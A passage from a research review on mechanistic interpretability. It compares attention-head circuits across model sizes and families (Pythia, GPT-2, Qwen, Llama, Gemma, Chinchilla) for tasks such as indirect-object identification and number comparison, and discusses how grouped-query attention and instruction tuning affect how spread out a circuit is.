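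Reliance on punctuation falls as the models get larger, but each size comes from a different family, and any of several other differences could explain the change. DeepSeek-Coder specialises in programming, Gemma 2 2B learned from a larger model's outputs, and the three models can handle very different lengths of text, which Chauhan and colleagues suggest may matter. The researchers also fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters but used a lighter method for the other two.

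### Does family matter more than size?

When model sizes differ by about a factor of two, family seems to matter more than size. Qwen3 keeps the same stages and nearly the same mix of heads from 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the same pattern of head sharing between tasks from 4 to 8 billion. Models from different families with about 8 billion parameters differ in which positions matter most, which tasks share heads and how much ablation reduces performance.

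However, comparing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters is a weak test of the effect of size. Qwen3's dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. *Positions Are Not Facts* lists 28 layers of 16 heads for the smallest (448 heads in total) and 64 layers of 64 heads for the largest (4,096). A circuit that hardly changes between the 8 and 14 billion parameter models, which have 1,152 and 1,600 heads, could still look very different in the smallest or largest model.

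## Whether the algorithm survives a change of size in simpler tasks

On tasks simpler than logic, models of different sizes from the same family usually follow the same broad steps, although different heads may carry them out. Small models can solve these tasks, so researchers have compared more sizes than in the logic studies. But none of the tasks has a correct answer that conflicts with world knowledge, so we can't learn much from them about its influence.

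### Four tasks in the Pythia models

The claim that circuits are consistent across sizes comes mainly from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved throughout training on 300 billion tokens. They also measured how well the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models did the tasks, but didn't trace circuits in them because that would have taken too much computing power.

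| Task | Example prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary", not "John" |
| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" |

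To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much the model's performance would change if they corrupted each connection between its parts. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the performance. The estimate is much faster than patching every connection, but less accurate.

All the models except the smallest end up performing about equally well on each task. This is an advantage over the logic comparisons, where a difference between two circuits may just reflect a difference in accuracy.

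The abilities also appear at about the same point in training. Induction heads form soon after a model has been trained on 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability follows immediately. The heads that copy names form between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learns to identify indirect objects. This all happens in the first 3% of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models don't learn faster, and the two largest learn to identify indirect objects at roughly the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. One possible reason is that models learn the most common patterns in their training data first, and all the Pythia models are trained on the same data.

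### How a model finds the indirect object

The prompt about John and Mary contains two names, and the correct answer is the one that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small finds it, which it does 99.3% of the time. The main steps are:

1. **Detect the repetition.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that this name has occurred before.
2. **Redirect attention.** S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last position, where it makes the next group of heads attend less to "John".
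3. **Copy the other name.** Name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

GPT-2 Small also has negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to and so work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Similar heads in Pythia help the model reach the correct answer. Both names have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often, "John".

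GPT-2 Medium uses all the same components as GPT-2 Small, according to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). Its only active negative mover, head 19.1, lowers the score of "John". The syllogism circuit also has a head numbered 19.1, which lowers the score of the middle term, so GPT-2 Medium probably uses the same head for both tasks.

### Different heads, same steps

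Individual heads can lose their roles during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 becomes a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stops being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". Head 5.9 is the model's main successor head until late in training, when head 11.0 replaces it. The model's performance stays steady throughout.

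Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm for indirect objects also stays the same when the heads change. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that currently had each role and calculated three ratios:

- the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the answer, as a share of the direct effect of all heads;
- the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers, as a share of the effect of all heads on the name movers;
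- the effect of the induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads, again as a share of the total.

If a model switched to another algorithm, heads without these roles would contribute more and the ratios would fall. The ratios didn't fall much in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The first was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%.

This is good evidence that the main steps survive, both during training and across a 17-fold range of sizes. But a ratio just above 50% means that heads the explanation doesn't cover account for almost half of the effect. The third ratio is also lenient, because it counts any head with an above-average score for induction or for detecting duplicates. The types of head also differ between models, since Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and the larger models do.

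Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that their results come from a single model family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) has since extended the work on indirect objects to Pythia 6.9B and to Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

#### Circuit size and stability

Larger models tend to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of heads and MLP layers in its circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. However, Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for greater-than does.

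Simple copying doesn't follow this trend. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts 11 heads in Pythia 410M's induction circuit but only 3 in Pythia 1B's, though the 1B model has more parameters and a third as many heads in total.

Circuits in larger models also seem to be more stable during training. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's circuit with earlier ones by dividing the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either. This overlap was generally higher in larger models and had fewer sudden drops. Even so, the pronoun circuits changed considerably late in training.

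A different measure of stability gives the opposite result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in a sequence, using a fresh sample of similarly common words each time. The overlap between the circuits found in two searches of the same model fell from 0.79 in Pythia 70M to 0.38 in Pythia 1.4B. This study counted connections, while Tigges and colleagues counted heads and MLP layers. Pythia 70M has 1,300 connections and Pythia 1.4B has about 80,000, so a search of the larger model has many more ways to build a working circuit.

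The circuits with little overlap still did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran searches with rarer and more common words, and each circuit worked well on most of the other words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found by most of the searches were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If two circuits from one model can differ this much and still compute the same thing, a difference between a small model's circuit and a large model's is weak evidence that their algorithms differ.

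Retraining a model can also change its heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers up to 50 times each, changing only the random starting values. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other versions. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and deeper models differed more in their middle layers. The logic studies have only one model of each size, so some differences they attribute to size could come from variation between training runs.

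### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared circuits in six models from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?", which every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They made each corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers, which flips the correct answer between "Yes" and "No". The scores below are the share of the original preference that one head's clean output restores. Depth is the share of the model's layers that come before that head.

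| Model | Strongest head | Depth | Its score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In all four Qwen models, one or two heads just under two-thirds of the way through the layers have the largest effect. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the "Yes" and "No" prompts in the Qwen models were mixed together before the layer with the strongest head and separate after it. The researchers conclude that these heads create the signal for "greater than".

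The prompts separated earlier in the other two families. In Llama, they were already apart two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate seven layers before it. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the computation over more heads and that similar accuracy doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

The patching scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head scores about the same as Qwen2.5 7B's and is further ahead of the second-strongest head. So the case for treating Llama differently rests on the plots, which can miss information outside the two main directions. This seems to happen in Qwen3 1.7B, where head 15.9 restores 17% of the preference, so useful information is present two layers before the plots show any separation. Training a classifier on the activations at each layer would be a better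 test.

The Qwen circuits also differ more in their details than in their overall structure. In Qwen2.5 3B, head 20.12 feeds both of the main heads, which lead to separate neurons that promote "Yes" and "No". Bhardia and colleagues report the same branching structure in all four Qwen models, but the published measurements show it clearly only in the 1.7B and 3B models. In Qwen3 4B, the strongest measured connection scores only 0.02, compared with 0.15 in Qwen2.5 3B, and none of the listed connections involves the model's strongest head.

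The Llama and Gemma models are also the two largest in the study, so size could explain part of the difference between families. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5 7B, but Gemma has no close match in size.

Other circuits do carry over between families. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 that learns patterns from the prompt, and reports very similar results in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The paper tested whether each model had two particular types of head and whether one type affected the other. This is a looser standard than matching the layer where a signal first appears.

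### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that circuit methods work on much larger models. They studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions, focusing on how it gets from the correct answer to the matching letter (A, B, C or D).

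The algorithm can't be compared across Chinchilla model sizes because the smaller models can't choose the letter of the correct answer. On a general knowledge test, the 1-, 7- and 70-billion-parameter models chose the correct letter 25%, 26% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The two smaller models also failed a version that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given word.

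Patching worked much as it does in small models. Lieberum and colleagues found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that directly affect the answer and together recover most of the model's performance. Among them are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it. Other heads supply them with information about that option's content.

The correct letter heads seem to respond partly to an option's position in the list and partly to the familiar letters, though this was harder to establish. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough for it to work normally, and guessed that these encoded an option's position, such as "second item". If so, the labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the heads reduced to those three dimensions had only a third to a half of the expected effect.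 With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads hardly contributed, and the model did badly.

Lieberum and colleagues tried to summarise these heads as a short computer program. They concluded that a program like this can describe the circuit as a whole but leaves out details that matter for predicting what a head does with unusual labels.

### What counts as the same algorithm?

Whether two circuits run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The circuit for indirect objects shows this well.

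| Description | Does it stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Choose the name that occurs only once | Yes, in GPT-2 and in Pythia from 160M to 2.8B |
| Detect the repetition, redirect attention, copy the other name | Largely, in the same models |
| Which types of head take part, and whether they help | No: Pythia 160M lacks duplicate-token heads, and negative heads help in Pythia but not in GPT-2 Small |
| Which individual heads take part | No, not even during the training of one model |

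A claim that an algorithm survives a change of size needs to specify how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the two extremes. If the description includes only the prompt and the answer, any two models that give the same answers have the same algorithm. If it includes every internal value, only an exact copy of a model has the same algorithm.

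Sun and Toneva also developed a way to compare two models without describing their algorithms. They alter parts of each model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means there is no consistent difference, and 0 means each model is always closer to its own altered versions. They first tried this on small transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number exactly once. Four sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with two counting methods, so the score can reflect partial similarity.

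For indirect objects, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This supports the view that the algorithm changes more with family than with size. But models in the same family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

The most useful level of detail is probably the coarsest one that still predicts how a model behaves. By this standard, similar activation patterns aren't enough to show that Pythia 410M and 1B solve syllogisms in the same way, since their accuracy is so different. The description would also have to include the relative strength of copying and suppression. Likewise, the operator heads in Gemma 2 27B count as a new step only if the description includes how the model handles "and" and "or", rather than just finding the relevant fact.

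### From names and numbers to logic

The results for indirect objects make it more likely that the syllogism circuit also keeps its main steps as models grow. Both circuits use induction heads to detect a repeated term, then reduce that term's influence and carry the other term to the end of the prompt. They probably share a head in GPT-2 Medium.

But in a syllogism, the model also has to overcome its tendency to repeat the first premise. The prompt about John and Mary doesn't trigger the same tendency, because "gave a drink to" doesn't occur earlier in it. This may be why Pythia models from 160 million parameters upwards all learn to identify indirect objects, while their accuracy on syllogisms doesn't rise steadily with size.

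A bigger gap is that these tasks don't test whether world knowledge interferes with the algorithm. World knowledge gives a model no reason to prefer Mary to John, and what a model knows about numbers always agrees with the right answer to "Is 1923 > 1987?". An algorithm could therefore stay the same at every model size on these tasks and still become more vulnerable to interference from the model's beliefs.

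The Chinchilla study comes closest to separating knowledge from form. Lieberum and colleagues report, without giving the data, that largely the same heads and MLP layers produced the answer whether or not a question required knowledge. Knowledge may therefore affect the answer mostly through earlier parts of the model. If logic circuits work the same way, comparing their final heads across model sizes could miss the influence of belief entirely.

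A small change to the indirect object task would test this directly. In "When the doctor and the patient met, the patient gave the prescription to the", the usual rule gives "doctor", but everyday knowledge favours "patient". If the roles are swapped, the rule and everyday knowledge both favour "patient". Researchers could run both versions on all the Pythia models that already solve the original task, measure whether the gap between the versions grows with model size, and patch the heads to find where the gap arises.

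## Whether circuits spread over more heads in larger models

Larger models seem to use more attention heads for the same task, though often a smaller share of their heads. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about this. Armstrong found in *Written Once, Read Differently* that the ten most important heads account for less of an effect in larger models. Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale* argues that the type of attention matters more than size. Neither study tests logic, but both are relevant to the hypothesis about world knowledge, which is based partly on the more complex head contributions in GPT-2 XL.

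### How one answer influences the next

A model that has just answered "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" may respond differently to "Is chess physically demanding?" than if it had answered "No". Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation and measured its influence on the second. If ℓ is the log-odds of "Yes" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "No"), the influence, or coupling, is:

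κ = ℓ(second answer, after "Yes") − ℓ(second answer, after "No")

A positive coupling means the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. The study covers 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers, with six questions about each. Asking every pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gives 3,600 ordered pairs. The 22 models have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

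Armstrong ranked the heads by the estimated effect of patching each one. The estimate multiplies the difference between a head's outputs in the two conversations by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that output would move the second answer. Armstrong computed the ranking on half of the subjects, then tested the ten highest-ranked heads on the other half by replacing their outputs in the "No" conversation with those from the "Yes" conversation. A score of 1 means that this reproduces the whole coupling. Ten random heads never scored above 0.10.

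Qwen2.5 has the most sizes of any model family in the study. The head counts below come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the scores are for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Attention heads | Ten heads as a share of all heads | Share of the coupling they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3.0% | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3.0% | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 1.7% | 0.70 |
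| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1.3% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.2% | 0.28 |

Ten heads can account for more than the whole coupling because other heads have the opposite effect. In the models with scores above 1, ablating the top ten heads reverses the coupling.

The other families mostly show the same trend. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models of any family, the top ten heads carry all of the coupling or more. They carry 0.41 to 0.79 of it in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.28 to 0.40 in the two models of 70 and 72 billion. Most of the drop is at the two ends of the size range. There is no clear trend between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in Gemma 2 the share rises slightly, from 0.42 at 9 billion to 0.48 at 27 billion.

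#### Training changes the spread too

Instruction tuning has about as large an effect as model size. For three models, Armstrong also tested the base version, which has had only the original training.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.24 | 0.52 |

By this measure, the base versions are as concentrated as the smallest instruction-tuned models. A later instruction-tuned release of Qwen3 4B, built on the same base model, scores 1.24. So three models with the same architecture range from 0.69 to 1.34. Armstrong tested no base model above about 8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the largest models also spread the coupling over more heads before instruction tuning.

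The prompt also matters. Armstrong's main prompt asks the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. When a different prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, the same ten heads still carried 0.52 to 0.88 of the coupling in five of the six models tested. In the sixth, the later release of Qwen3 4B, they carried −0.70, meaning they pushed the second answer in the wrong direction.

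#### Many heads, one direction

These heads read a simple signal at every model size. The first answer shifts the residual stream along a direction that is largely the same for every question. Removing this direction from a range of layers leaves at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction leaves most of it. Larger models therefore seem to have more heads reading the same signal, which changes the implementation more than the algorithm.

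*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) studied induction in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. Removing the five clearest induction heads reduced the models' gain from induction by between 3.6% and 63.7%, so other heads must contribute. But deleting just two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82% to 96% of the ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

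### Ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model

The top ten heads can account for a much smaller share of the effect in a larger model even if the circuit takes up the same proportion of heads. Ten heads are 3% of the heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B but only 0.2% of those in Qwen2.5 72B. Suppose a task always used 3% of a model's heads and each contributed equally. The small model would use ten heads, which would account for the whole effect. The large model would use about 152, and any ten of them would account for less than 7%.

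The measured share at 72 billion parameters is 28%, about four times as high as in this example. The comparison is rough because real heads don't contribute equally, but it suggests that circuits in larger models involve more heads but a smaller fraction of the total.

However, the number of available heads can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B both have 448 heads, yet the share falls from 1.06 to 0.61. Qwen3 4B and 8B both have 1,152, and the share falls from 0.69 to 0.48. The larger model in each pair has wider layers. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models also have equal numbers of heads, but there the share rises, so the evidence from these three pairs is inconclusive.

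A fixed cutoff of ten also doesn't show how many heads would be enough. The coupling in the 72-billion-parameter model might depend on 30 heads or on several hundred. Plotting the share of the coupling carried by the top 1%, 2% and 5% of heads would make models of different sizes easier to compare.

### Standard and grouped-query attention

Venkatesh compared the Pythia models with Qwen2.5, and the two families use different types of attention. Pythia, like GPT-2, uses standard attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. The query heads in a group can still attend to different positions because their queries differ.

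Developers use grouped-query attention because it is faster. To generate each new token, a model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory, and sharing them between heads reduces the amount to load. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) tested this on Google's T5 XXL. With eight groups, the time per example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average quality score hardly changed (47.2 to 47.1).

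Venkatesh counted how many heads it takes to cause 80% damage to a model's performance. On the indirect object task, this takes two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. The difference is larger for induction, which Venkatesh tested on repeated random tokens.

| Model | Type of attention | Heads removed for 80% damage to induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Standard | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Standard | 28 |
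| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Grouped-query | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 6 |

In the table, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B are close in size but need very different numbers of removals. Within each family, though, the largest model needs more removals than the smallest. This agrees with the larger circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in larger Pythia models.

The two studies are therefore compatible. All of Armstrong's models use grouped-query attention, so standard versus grouped-query attention can't explain the trend in that study. Attention type could affect how concentrated circuits are overall, while size and training could affect how much they spread within each type. Differences in method could also affect the results. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between the circuits that two search methods produced for the same task, but an overlap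 of 0.56 between the circuits that one of those methods produced for different tasks.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

#### One removal can affect several heads

The counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5 may not measure the same thing. In Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, each key-value head serves seven query heads, and in the 1.5B model it serves six. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head disables all the query heads that use it, which concentrates the damage in one layer. In Pythia, removing a head's keys and values disables only that head.

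The rankings for the name task suggest that the procedure may have credited every head in a group with the damage from losing their shared keys and values. The five highest-scoring heads are 23.0 to 23.4 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, 0.6 to 0.10 in the 1.5B model, and 0.1 to 0.5 in the 7B model. In each model, all five belong to a single group of query heads, which would be a surprising coincidence if each score reflected only that head's own effect.

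If each removal in the induction test took out a separate key-value head, Qwen2.5 7B would instead have a less concentrated circuit than Pythia 6.9B, both by number of query heads and by share of heads. Qwen2.5 7B has only 112 key-value heads, so removing six would take out 5.4% of them and disable 42 query heads. The 28 heads removed in Pythia 6.9B are 2.7% of its 1,024.

Removing the output of one query head at a time would be fairer. This is possible in both types of model because each query head contributes separately to the residual stream.

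Sharing keys and values could still have a real effect, because it gives heads fewer separate sources of information, and training might then give a few groups a larger role. But the current counts can't distinguish this from the effect of removing several heads at once.

#### Damage at layer 0

In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the five highest-scoring heads for the name task are all in layer 0, the first layer. Heads there read the token vectors before any other layer has added to them. They can detect that a name has occurred twice, so they could be part of the circuit. But almost everything later in the model depends on their output, so removing a group of them might damage the processing of any text.

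*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studied a small model with four layers of four heads. It reports that once the model had learned its task, all four heads in the first layer were critical, because they read the input tokens. However, the experiment set the heads' outputs to zero, which is less reliable than mean ablation.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes the kind of control that would help here. In a model with 16 heads in layer 0, removing four of them partway through training cut task accuracy from 98% to 40% but hardly affected prediction of ordinary text (the loss, where lower is better, rose from 3.47 to 3.57). Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 98%. This suggests a circuit for the task. Removing all 16 was much less informative because it also raised the loss on ordinary text to 4.10. The equivalent test for Qwen2.5 would measure ordinary text prediction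 after removing the layer-0 group, and compare the damage with the effect of removing another group in the same layer.

#### Other differences between the families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in much more than their attention. The Qwen Team trained its models on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as were used to train Pythia, and included more mathematics and code. Longer training might produce more specialised heads whatever the type of attention.

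Other models with grouped-query attention don't always have concentrated circuits. When Bhardia and colleagues studied how models compare numbers, no head stood out in Gemma 2 9B, which shares keys and values between pairs of heads. Concentration can vary even within one model on one task. In Qwen2.5 3B, the strongest head restored 27% of the preference for the right answer with two-digit numbers, 37% with four digits and 47% with eight.

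The best way to isolate the effect of attention type would be to change it in an existing model. Ainslie and colleagues do this by averaging the keys and values within each group of heads, then training the model for another 5% of its original training. Applying this to Pythia 1.4B and repeating the induction test would keep the size and most of the training the same. A second copy with the extra training but standard attention would serve as a control.

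### Spreading and world knowledge

Venkatesh also tested factual recall, with 493 prompts such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh reports that above a certain size of Qwen2.5, the circuit collapses into a single bottleneck, so that removing it destroys the ability at once instead of gradually, and calls this a phase transition. But the study includes only three sizes of Qwen2.5, so one side of the transition must rest on a single model. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, so it is uncertain at what size the change happens.

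The Pythia results depend on which facts the test includes. When Venkatesh switched to a set of easier facts shared by the models, the highest-scoring head moved from layer 12 to layer 23 in Pythia 1.4B and from layer 4 to layer 16 in Pythia 6.9B. A difference in the circuit between two model sizes could therefore arise because the larger model knows harder facts.

Even with these problems, factual recall is a useful comparison for the contamination hypothesis. It depends on stored knowledge more than any other task in these studies, yet it has one of the most concentrated circuits. Induction on random tokens takes 28 head removals to cause 80% damage in Pythia 6.9B, even though it needs no world knowledge. The number of heads in a circuit is therefore a poor guide to how much world knowledge it uses.

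Armstrong's results support the same conclusion. Both conversations ask the same questions about the same subject, so most of what the model knows about chess affects both and cancels out of the coupling. The remaining influence comes from one word in the prompt, and it still spreads over more heads in the largest models. Such spreading can come from more available heads, redundancy or instruction tuning, without the model relying more on belief.

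If the syllogism circuit took up the same proportion of heads in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 Medium, it would grow from 15 heads to 47 without any change in what it does. The complex head contributions in GPT-2 XL are therefore weaker evidence that world knowledge plays a larger role in that model.
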